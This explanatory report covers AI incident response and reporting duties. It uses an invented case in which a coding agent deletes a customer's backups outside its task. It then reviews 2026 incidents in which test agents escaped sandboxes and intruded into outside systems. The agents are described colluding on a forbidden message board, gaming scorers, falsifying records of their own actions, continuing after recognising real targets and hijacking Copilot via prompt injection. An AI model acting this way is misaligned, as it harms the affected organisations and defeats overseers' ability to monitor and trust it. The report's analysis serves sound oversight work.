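Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the public safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that about half described a dedicated incident response process. OpenAI summarises its process, the AI Safety Incident Response Plan, in its Frontier Governance Framework. The company expects to learn of incidents from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators, the press, and reviews of activity on and off its platform.

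Most of these channels depend on people. In a cloud-service study by Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people reported 38.3% of the incidents. Monitors may miss a larger share than that, because nobody can count the incidents that neither a person nor a monitor noticed.

The next step is triage, in which staff decide whether the event is a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams need to know. OpenAI uses broad definitions at this stage and works out separately whether the law requires a report. This is sensible because an engineer who has just found missing files shouldn't have to interpret a statute before anyone responds. Staff should judge severity by what could still happen as well as by the damage so far. When the engineer at the invented company raised the alarm at 15:10, nobody knew whether the second copy was complete or whether the agent was deleting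 other customers' files.

Containment means stopping the harm from continuing or spreading. The engineer on duty stopped the agent at 15:22, as the company's emergency rule allowed. Before restoring the files, staff should copy the logs, the live settings and the contents of the folder, because restoring would overwrite the folder as the agent left it.

EU law applies a similar principle to serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), during an investigation a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Its examples include changing the configuration, overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying logs. The provider doesn't have to wait for permission, so it can still make repairs quickly.

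Evidence can also expire. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend that developers keep complete activity logs for an initial period, and longer if an event needs investigation. They report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which the companies normally stored nothing. With a 30-day limit, the invented company would have lost its best evidence if the engineer had noticed the missing files in July.

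The first report goes out before investigators have established the causes and the extent of the harm. A final report then sets out their findings and the corrective actions. At OpenAI, the investigation covers the root cause, scope and impact, and the company then works on longer-term solutions. It says that it "may also conduct a retrospective if needed" to document lessons and deal with unfinished actions. Making this review optional is risky because people whose actions contributed to the incident may be the ones who decide to skip it. OpenAI's summary also omits how staff preserve evidence and who may close an incident.

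### What can wait until later

The first report has to help people decide what to do next, so speed matters more than completeness. At 16:00 the invented company's duty engineer filed this one:

> At 09:10 today the coding agent deleted about 1,100 files from a customer's backup folder, which was outside its task. The monitor raised no alert. A colleague noticed at 15:10 and I stopped the agent at 15:22. We have found a second copy but have not checked that it is complete. We don't know whether other customers have lost files. The alert threshold rose from 0.70 to 0.80 on 18 May. The cause is unknown. The next report is due by noon tomorrow.

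It took a few minutes to write, and the head of safety can see from it which two questions are most urgent. The table shows how each part of the report should develop.

| Field | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Times | Detection, with an estimate of the start | Confirmed start and end |
| System | Exact version and live settings | Any difference from the approved baseline |
| Recent changes | A list from the change records | Which of them contributed |
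| What happened | What people or logs observed | The full sequence of actions |
| Harm | Known harm, and what might still happen | Final extent, and what could have happened |
| Causes | Suspicions, or "unknown" | Causes that investigators tested, including those they ruled out |
| Corrective actions | Steps taken to contain the harm | Further changes, each with an owner, a date and a check |

Exact times let a company measure how long harm goes unnoticed, but the end of an incident can be hard to define. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission's template leaves unclear whether an incident ends when someone repairs the system or when the harm stops. In IR-009, the agent stopped at 15:22, staff finished restoring the files at 17:45, and a permanent fix took two more days. A report should give all three times and label them.

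The version and settings have to cover everything that shaped the agent's behaviour, including the model, the system prompt, the tools and their permissions, and the monitor and its threshold. Ezell and colleagues add technical details such as the random seed, a number that fixes the chance element in a model's output, because investigators may need to rerun the incident.

A list of recent changes gives investigators somewhere to start, but it can also mislead them because the latest change is easy to blame. The list should therefore go back further than the last change and include changes to the monitor and to suppliers' models.

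Incident reports should describe events separately from their explanation. Sidhu and colleagues propose a template in which reporters describe observable behaviour first and put suspected causes in another field. The statement "the agent deleted 1,140 files" will remain true even if the investigation disproves an explanation such as "the agent got confused".

Actual and possible harm also need separate entries. The customer in IR-009 lost nothing, so a report of only the actual harm would make the incident look trivial, but a reader who saw only the possible harm might think the backups had been permanently lost.

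Each important claim needs a label showing how certain it is. Sidhu and colleagues have reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. The "unknown" option matters because people who have to fill in a box often guess, and later readers may mistake the guess for a finding. The report should also identify the evidence for each cause, such as a log, an experiment or an engineer's opinion.

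### Why official templates differ

The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a form for telling a national authority that a product may have caused serious harm. It has many fields for identifying the provider and the product, including serial number, batch number and software version. The first report needs only preliminary conclusions, and the provider gives the root causes in the final one. The provider must also declare whether it has reviewed its risk assessment and whether the assessment is still adequate.

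These choices suit the aims listed in the Commission's draft guidance: early warning, accountability, timely corrective measures by authorities, and public trust. An authority that may have to order a product off the market needs to know exactly which product it is and whom to contact.

The form is less useful for engineering. It has no field for changes made before the incident, and none for the owner or due date of a corrective action. The field for "date and time of detection" has a format only for the date, so it would not show the six-hour delay in IR-009. The form also counts only affected users. In one of the Commission's own examples of a reportable incident, a recruitment system excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, and the count could miss those candidates because they may never have used the system.

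The OECD, by contrast, intends its framework of 29 criteria as a global benchmark, so reports from different countries and industries have to be comparable. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the framework emphasises how people were using the system, how autonomous it was and whether several systems interacted. Reporters choose causes from set categories, such as human error, intentional misuse or overreliance, and state whether each was direct or contributing. The framework also covers affected groups beyond users, such as children, trade unions and businesses. Set categories make incidents easier to count, but a reporter who has to choose one on the first day may choose wrongly.

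Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposed components for a mandatory reporting system that would cover near misses as well as harm. CSET wants more technical documentation than the Commission does, including model cards and dataset descriptions, and wants reporters to assess how often the harm occurs and whether it can be remedied. These details would help analysts look for causes across many incidents, but Sidhu and colleagues warn that some may be hard to assess when the first report is due.

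The most capable general-purpose models also have a separate form, which Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) dates to 4 November 2025. The AI Act requires providers of these models to "keep track of, document and report" information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

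A company's internal report should contain more than any of these forms, because its main purpose is to get the system changed. Staff can then copy the relevant parts into whichever form an authority requires. They can't reliably write the internal report from a completed form, because someone who has filled in only the Commission's form for high-risk systems may never have looked for a recent change such as CR-047.

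### How to look for causes

A draft of the EU's Code of Practice called for a root cause analysis of serious incidents but, as Ezell and colleagues pointed out, the EU had not explained how to do one. They propose a framework for AI agents based on methods from industries such as aviation, where investigators trace a chain of causes back from the final mistake. It has three categories:

- System factors are choices in design and development that stay the same wherever people use the agent. They include training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, and scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its users and tools.
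- Contextual factors belong to the particular occasion. They include an unclear task, a tool with excessive permissions, and false or malicious information.
- Cognitive errors are visible failures in how the agent does the task. It may overlook something, misinterpret it, choose a bad course of action or carry out a good one incorrectly. The researchers use the term for convenience and don't assume that an agent thinks like a person.

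System and contextual factors lead to the cognitive error, which is the most direct cause of the harm. Some factors fit more than one category, so the researchers advise investigators to choose whichever best helps them find a remedy.

Their main worked example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private information without the user clicking on anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. The system factor was that Copilot's scaffolding failed to filter out the malicious input or block the harmful output. The contextual factor was the attacker's email in an inbox that Copilot could access. The cognitive error is uncertain. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have identified them and complied anyway.

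These two errors could need different remedies. Better labelling of outside text might correct the first but not the second. Ezell and colleagues conclude that public information isn't enough to determine which error occurred, and that investigators would need the activity logs, the model's written reasoning and the record of changes to Copilot's defences.

In IR-009, the contextual factors were a full disk, an instruction that set no limits, and permission to delete files anywhere on the customer's drive. One system factor was a system prompt that didn't require the agent to ask before deleting files outside its task. The cognitive error is uncertain in the same way as in EchoLeak. The agent may have mistaken the backups for rubbish, or it may have recognised them and deleted them anyway.

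This analysis explains the deletion better than it explains why nobody noticed it for six hours. The monitor could count as part of the scaffolding, but the framework has no separate category for management decisions such as the approval of CR-047. Aviation's classification system, which Ezell and colleagues cite as a model, has two levels for such causes, organisational influences and unsafe supervision. Investigators of AI incidents should add both to the framework.

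CR-047 shows why investigators have to ask what would have happened without the change. At the old threshold of 0.70, the deletion would have raised an alert, but staff could read only 150 of about 418 alerts a day, so the chance that someone would have read this one was about 36%. CR-047 reduced that chance to zero. It was a contributing cause because without it the company would have been more likely to catch the deletion sooner.

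Dealing with deletions separately would be a better remedy than restoring the old threshold of 0.70. The old threshold would give staff a 36% chance of seeing the next deletion like this one, but they would miss more than half the harmful actions they now catch.

### Why the model's explanation is weak evidence

Asking the model is the easiest way to look for the cause of an incident, but its answer may not identify the real cause. Suppose an agent deletes some backups and, when engineers ask why, replies that it took the files for leftovers because the folder was called "old". The explanation is plausible, but the model produced it after the event, when asked for a reason. It could produce an equally fluent explanation whether or not the folder's name had affected what it did.

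The reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence than an explanation written afterward. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping this reasoning because it may contain a false assumption or an explicit plan. But they also warn that it doesn't always match the process that produces the action, and a reward error like Anthropic's could make the mismatch worse.

Investigators should therefore treat the model's account as a hypothesis and test it. The invented company copied the customer's project, including the full disk, into an isolated environment and gave the agent the same task 50 times. It then repeated the experiment, changing one thing at a time.

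| Conditions in the invented experiment | Runs in which the agent deleted backups |
|---|---|
| Same as on 27 May | 9 of 50 |
| Folder renamed from "old" to "backups-keep" | 8 of 50 |
| Original name, with a new line in the system prompt about asking before deleting files outside the task | 1 of 50 |

Renaming the folder made almost no difference, so the experiment gives little support to the agent's explanation. It doesn't rule that explanation out, because a small effect could easily fail to show up in 50 runs. The new line in the system prompt made a much larger difference. If the line had no effect, a gap at least as large as 9 against 1 would arise by chance less than 2% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test, p = 0.016).

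Even with the prompt as a remedy, the agent still deleted the backups once in 50 attempts, so the company also needs to restrict the agent's permissions. These tests were possible only because staff copied the folder before restoring the files.

### IR-009, written badly and well

A busy team might have written IR-009 like this:

> On 27 May the agent made an error and deleted some files. We restored them and reminded staff to watch the agent closely.

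It could all be true, but "made an error" could describe a malicious email, a software bug or a permission that the agent should never have had. It also puts the whole fault on the agent and hides the company's decisions about the agent's permissions, its system prompt and the monitor's threshold. The reminder wouldn't have helped on the day of the incident, because the people who read alerts hadn't received one.

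The good version, which the invented company completed on 5 June 2026, takes about a page.

| Field | Final text of the invented IR-009 | Certainty and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Times on 27 May | The deletion began at 09:10. An engineer noticed at 15:10. The duty engineer stopped the agent at 15:22. Staff restored the last file at 17:45. | Known, from logs |
| System | Agent version 3.2, scoring model 1.4, threshold 0.80. The agent could delete files anywhere on the customer's drive. | Known, from a copy of the live settings |
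| Recent changes | CR-047 raised the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 on 18 May. We found no other change in May. | Known for our own settings; unknown for suppliers' unannounced changes |
| What happened | The customer told the agent to repair a build. The disk was full. The agent deleted 1,140 backup files outside the project. The monitor scored the deletion 0.74 and raised no alert. | Known, from logs |
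| Actual harm | The customer had no main backup for about eight and a half hours and lost no data. | Known; every restored file matched the second copy |
| Possible harm | Without the second copy, the customer would have lost eight months of backups. | Estimated, from file dates |
| Cause: permissions | The agent did not need to delete files outside the project folder but was able to. | Known, from settings |
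| Cause: system prompt | The prompt did not tell the agent to ask first. | Supported by 100 test runs |
| Cause: monitoring | One threshold covered all actions, and the tests for CR-047 included no deletions. | Known, from ADR-012 and CR-047 |
| Unresolved | Why the agent chose the backups. It blamed the folder's name, but tests gave this little support. | Unknown |
| Similar events | We found two other deletions since 18 May that scored from 0.70 to just under 0.80. Both removed temporary files. | Known for deletions; we have not searched other actions |

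The last row matters because the incident was probably not the only harmful action that nobody saw. According to the company's figures, three harmful actions a day score between the old threshold and the new one, or about 27 in nine days. The monitor would have scored roughly 2,700 actions in that range over the same period. At 60 per shift, reading them all would take 45 shifts, so the investigators searched for deletions first and stated what they had left out.

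Each corrective action has an owner, a date and a check:

| Corrective action | Owner | Due | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict deletions to the agent's project folder | Head of engineering | 29 May (done) | An engineer attempts 20 deletions elsewhere, and the system blocks all 20 |
| Add 40 harmful deletions to the monitor's test set | Head of monitoring | 12 June | Someone outside the team confirms that results for deletions appear separately |
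| Read 35 randomly chosen actions a day that score from 0.70 to just under 0.80 | Head of monitoring | 8 June | The head of safety reviews the number of harmful actions found each month |
| Decide whether to replace the single threshold in ADR-012 | Head of safety | 19 June | The safety committee reviews the written decision |

The third action provides the random sample that CR-047 lacked. If the company's estimates are right, the sample should include about one harmful action every three days. Finding many more would mean that CR-047 was based on a bad estimate.

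The company should also use the checks to decide when to close the incident, because a team can finish a corrective action on time without making anything safer. For example, if two of the 20 test deletions succeed, IR-009 should stay open, even though the head of engineering met the 29 May deadline.

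## How well have AI companies reported their own incidents?

The customer in IR-009 had chosen to let the agent onto its machines. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic entered the computer systems of organisations that had not agreed to let them in, and the companies had to decide whom to tell, how soon and in how much detail.

Most of these agents were taking tests of hacking ability. Developers run such tests in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and switch off some of the usual safeguards to find out what a model can do. An agent that got out therefore had fewer safeguards than the models customers use.

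### Who knew, and when

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. It announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 19 July, an alert about its own systems led OpenAI to investigate. The next day, its staff connected OpenAI to the attack and told Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

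That announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found six in which a Claude model had entered the live systems of an outside organisation. Three organisations were affected, and the earliest intrusion dated from April. The two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. This is good evidence for publishing incident reports, because without OpenAI's disclosure these intrusions might never have been discovered.

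In the third case, an OpenAI agent was working on a task about medical spending, not a hacking test, when it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. The intrusion happened early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team found it during a review of old runs and had documented it by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The news was public by 24 September, when Health Tech World published *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026).

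| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three organisations | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11 to 13 July | From April | 19 June |
| First to detect it | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in a later review | OpenAI, in a later review |
| Developer knew by | 20 July | 24 July | 12 August |
| Developer told the affected party | 20 July | 27 July (one still not reached on 30 July) | 10 September |
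| Public knew of the developer's role | 21 July | 30 July | By 24 September |
| Days from intrusion to notice | 9 | At least 88 for the earliest | 83 |
| Days from discovery to notice | 0 | 3 | At least 29 |

The last two rows measure different failures. Anthropic's earliest intrusion went unreported for longer than the Medicare one, but Anthropic started telling the victims three days after finding it. Finding intrusions sooner takes better monitoring, whereas a company that has already found one mostly just has to decide to send a message. The figures can't be used to rank the companies, because a developer that never searched its old records would have no delays to report.

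### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, is most useful on the weeks before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that should have been isolated left notes for each other. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to the same kind of activity in a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a piece of shared internal software. The responders took the software offline, revoked the agents' credentials and restarted the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the agents reached the internet again the next day.

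The leaders who handled the July incident did not understand why the message board mattered, although other staff had seen it in May and June. Those sightings were near misses, and a short written report in May might have given the July responders a reason to keep the tests switched off. OpenAI also records the advice of 27 June without the reasons for it, so a reader can't tell whether the staff on call misjudged the danger or lacked the authority to stop the run.

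OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, since few outsiders could have discovered any of it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI's own two accounts, published on the same day, differ on how much blame it accepts. Its technical report says that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its summary for general readers, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits fault by saying they "should have".

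In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That was true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but according to the later technical report, the alert came three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack, and at first nobody at OpenAI connected the two.

### What the outside investigators added

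OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved. Their joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), also appeared on 26 August. It describes three visits to OpenAI's offices, totalling six days. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They also questioned nine researchers.

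OpenAI had selected the transcripts by keyword search, so the investigators needed to know how much was missing. They picked 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. From the matches, they estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This is a sensible test, but it couldn't reveal an event missing from both the transcripts and the board data, and OpenAI supplied both.

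The investigators reported that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. They also found that agents had worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that at least 96 transcripts contained falsified entries. All the examples they found were small experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI's summary lists four patterns of misbehaviour that contributed to the incident (cheating for reward, persistence, unauthorised communication and adopting other agents' goals), but omits the falsification of records. This seems important enough to include, since every later investigation will depend on such records.

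The two accounts also differ on motive. In July, OpenAI said the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. They held back because they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had got them, which OpenAI's version did not do. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In its August summary, OpenAI accepted much of this but still called looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident.

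If agents want to steal answers, a company can store the answers somewhere safer. That won't help much if they want to deceive whatever marks their work. The company then has to stop giving them tasks they can pass only by deception.

There were many such tasks. According to OpenAI, its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the test's designers that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into by the intended route, which would be at least 269 of the 898. If the estimate is right and applies to OpenAI's version of the test, its models had given "correct" answers to about 70 or more tasks that had no legitimate solution. The estimate is rough, and a reader needs both documents to make the comparison, but it suggests that the test's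 earlier scores already included some cheating, when scoring didn't check for it.

### What the terms of an investigation can hide

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the models' behaviour, including one that OpenAI had asked to add about whether the nature of the test had contributed. OpenAI set the period to be investigated, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigation didn't cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation or its planned fixes. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and their job didn't include confirming it. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of the missed warnings, the part of the incident that reflects worst on its management.

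The agreed questions also excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The Medicare intrusion happened a week before the first date in scope. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, before the investigators' last visit on 15 and 16 August. Nothing in the published record suggests that OpenAI deliberately kept it from them, but the agreed questions gave them no reason to ask about it. Services Australia still hadn't heard from OpenAI when the three documents came out on 26 August.

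OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from the joint report. As a safeguard, the investigators negotiated a statement at the top disclosing whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions. According to that statement, it hadn't, except where noted in the text. One exception is details of how the main model was trained and used, which bear directly on why it behaved as it did. The investigators couldn't run that model either, because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident.

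Even with good access, investigators may soften what they write. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they knew that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this influenced some of their judgement calls during drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator whom the company couldn't refuse future access would not face this pressure.

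The investigators also had far too much material for people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case it described an agent's deceptive act without making clear that the act was deceptive. The investigators found no instance of it lying to them but weren't confident that they would have noticed. A model from another developer would have been a better choice where possible, though using one would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor.

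METR's own proposals go much further than the terms it accepted. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation should trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the planned fixes would address the causes. That could take weeks or months, and METR argues that a narrower first inquiry can give the public basic facts sooner. This is a fair defence of the August report if a fuller inquiry follows.

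### Anthropic's account of its own causes

Anthropic blamed its models' intrusions on a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. Each model's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected, so the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend).

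Its own evidence is less favourable than that. At one organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four runs that the target was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a harmful software package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that the internet it could see was fake. A third, newer model stopped when it realised that its target was real. The faulty connection explains how the models reached outside systems, but not why two of them carried on. An investigator using the categories of Ezell and colleagues would record the connection as a contextual factor and the decisions to carry on as model errors, and would want a remedy for each.

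To its credit, Anthropic published the facts a reader would need to disagree with it. It also pointed out that three isolated incidents can't establish that newer models behave better. But its account of whom it notified is incomplete. The harmful package ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company that Anthropic counts among the three victims. Anthropic notified the registry that had hosted the package, but doesn't say whether it contacted the owners of the other 14 systems.

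Outside scrutiny was slower to arrive at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Irregular helped with the review, but it had a reputation to protect because it had supplied the faulty environment. In July, Anthropic said it was discussing an investigation with METR that would give METR all the transcripts and let it run the models involved, which is more access than METR had at OpenAI. Anthropic was still planning the METR investigation when it published its follow-up on 31 August.

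### Do the reasons for delay fit the dates?

A company might wait to report an incident because it doesn't yet know what happened. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which can explain why it didn't learn of the Medicare intrusion until August. Incomplete knowledge can't easily explain why OpenAI then waited another 29 days, because in July it had published preliminary findings about Hugging Face one day after making the connection, while its staff were still rebuilding the affected systems.

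OpenAI openly corrected some of those findings. On 28 July, it clarified that the unnamed "pre-release" model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. It also disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, as Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported. Hugging Face also revised its account, toning down a claim about answer keys. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that such changes are not failures of reporting, because a dated correction preserves what each organisation knew at the time. He is right, so a company can safely report early if it labels its uncertainties and updates them.

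Security is a better reason for keeping details from the public, but not from the system's owner. Describing a flaw before anyone has fixed it helps attackers, so Anthropic had grounds for withholding most of its transcripts to protect the organisations affected. But an owner can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about. In July, OpenAI told the maker of its compromised internal software about a flaw one day after finding the damage. Services Australia waited at least 29 days to be told about the weakness in its portal, and others could have found and used it in that time.

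Fear of legal consequences is hard to test for because companies have little incentive to admit it. OpenAI's technical report mentions that outside lawyers took part in the response and that some of the technical experts worked for those lawyers. This is normal after a serious breach and doesn't show that the lawyers slowed anything down. The dates of disclosure are more suggestive, though three cases are too few to settle the matter. OpenAI disclosed fastest when discovery was most likely, since Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. It took a month in the Medicare case, which nobody outside the company knew about. Anthropic doesn't fit this pattern, because it began telling its victims within three days even though they hadn't noticed the incident.

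The way OpenAI notified the Australian government caused further trouble. It emailed an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public and described the subject as a "security vulnerability". In the message, OpenAI did explain that one of its models had got into the server, what the model had read and what the company had found no sign of, such as access to patients' records. But staff didn't open the email for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. The government was responsible for some of that delay, but OpenAI had better contacts available. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of a news report, says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met the deputy prime minister about a week before the company formally notified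 the government.

OpenAI has since conceded most of this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*), and the company admitted that its initial responses "fell short" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the committee that they could choose whether to tell victims (Reuters, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). In November, the Australian government accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review into the incident, including one to make such reports compulsory.

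### Which corrective actions can outsiders check?

OpenAI's technical report contains a long plan covering security, monitoring, training and incident response, but unlike IR-009, the plan lists no owners or completion dates. Several items under the heading "Changes made" are things the company "is developing". A reader a year later would struggle to tell which promises the company had kept.

Some of the new rules are precise enough for an auditor to test. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of written reasoning in all training and evaluation where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. Staff on duty who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Had that rule applied on 27 June, the default answer would not have been "stopping is not required". But only someone with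 access to OpenAI's alert logs can tell whether staff follow the rule.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve the monitors with which it re-examined old runs. If the current system includes those improvements, it was tested on an incident that had helped shape it. A fairer test would use incidents that played no part in the tuning. The Medicare run might be one, if OpenAI kept the full transcript.

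Anthropic's promises are fewer and some are easier to verify. It promised to publish a lightly redacted transcript of the harmful-package incident within a week and to work with METR on a review, so anyone can look for both documents. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written summary in the OECD's incident monitor, lists other measures, including a temporary halt in training, stronger security and organisational changes, but outsiders can't confirm any of these from a summary. Anthropic could make at least the most important fix checkable by asking a tester with no stake in the result to try to reach the internet from the rebuilt environment, and publishing the number of attempts and successes.

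## Which incidents must be reported, and does compulsion work?

The invented company could write IR-009 only because an engineer noticed the missing files and told someone. If that engineer had quietly restored them from the second copy, the safety team might never have known. Even a company with a legal duty to report incidents can't report those that its staff keep to themselves or don't recognise.

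### What a company should ask of its staff

A reporting rule for staff should describe triggers that an engineer can recognise without legal advice, such as an agent acting outside its task, a safeguard failing or a log that doesn't match what happened. It should also cover near misses, such as the forbidden message board that OpenAI's staff saw weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

The internal reporting deadline has to be much shorter than any legal one. The EU's time limits run from when a company "becomes aware" of an incident, and a regulator could argue that the company became aware when its engineer did. In that case, if the news took three days to reach the legal department, a two-day limit would already have passed.

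Reports should go to a named person outside the team that runs the system, with a second route in case that person is involved. Commitment 8 of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to assign four responsibilities for risk, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Of the people with these responsibilities, the owner of a risk is a poor choice to receive reports about it, because the owner may have approved the change that caused the problem.

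The invented company's rule could read:

> Tell the safety duty officer the same day if an AI system acts outside its task or permissions, if a safeguard fails or someone bypasses it, or if you think harm nearly happened. Phone at once if the incident may still be happening. You don't need to know the cause to report it. If the duty officer is involved, write to the safety committee instead. We will not punish anyone for a mistake they report promptly, or for an honest report that turns out to be wrong. This protection does not cover deliberate harm or concealment.

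The promise not to punish people who report incidents is the hardest part to keep, because a manager can retaliate by cutting their bonuses or giving them dull work without mentioning the report. The safety committee could check for this by comparing their pay and duties with their colleagues' a year after the report. Commitment 8 also requires developers to promote a "healthy risk culture", which is difficult to demonstrate without such evidence.

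SB 53 protects fewer people than the company's rule would. According to CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, the law covers whistleblowers whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary software engineer who notices missing files may not qualify.

### The legal duties in December 2026

In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. California's requirement took effect in January 2026, and New York's begins on 1 January 2027.

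| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident involving the model | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
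| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | A safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | A state office |

### High-risk systems in the EU

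Article 73 concerns high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four kinds of harm:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

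The provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market, must report immediately once it establishes that its system caused the harm or probably did. The deadlines in days are maximums, and the provider can meet them with an incomplete first report. A "widespread infringement", which has a two-day limit, is a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several countries. The European Commission interprets this limit as applying only when the breach is also a serious incident.

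An organisation that uses a high-risk system, such as a hospital, must also report any serious incident it identifies, first to the provider and then to the authorities. It must do so immediately, which means within 24 hours under the Commission's draft guidance. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the organisation takes over the provider's reporting duty.

Reports normally go to the authority in the country where the incident happened, which has seven days to take appropriate measures. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires some reports to go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. These reports cover most high-risk systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and those in very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office then passes the relevant information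 to a national authority.

It is not clear whether anyone has to report under Article 73 yet. The Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for classifying high-risk systems, and the requirements for those systems, until December 2027 or August 2028. It didn't postpone Article 73, which is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading the reporting duty began on 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date.

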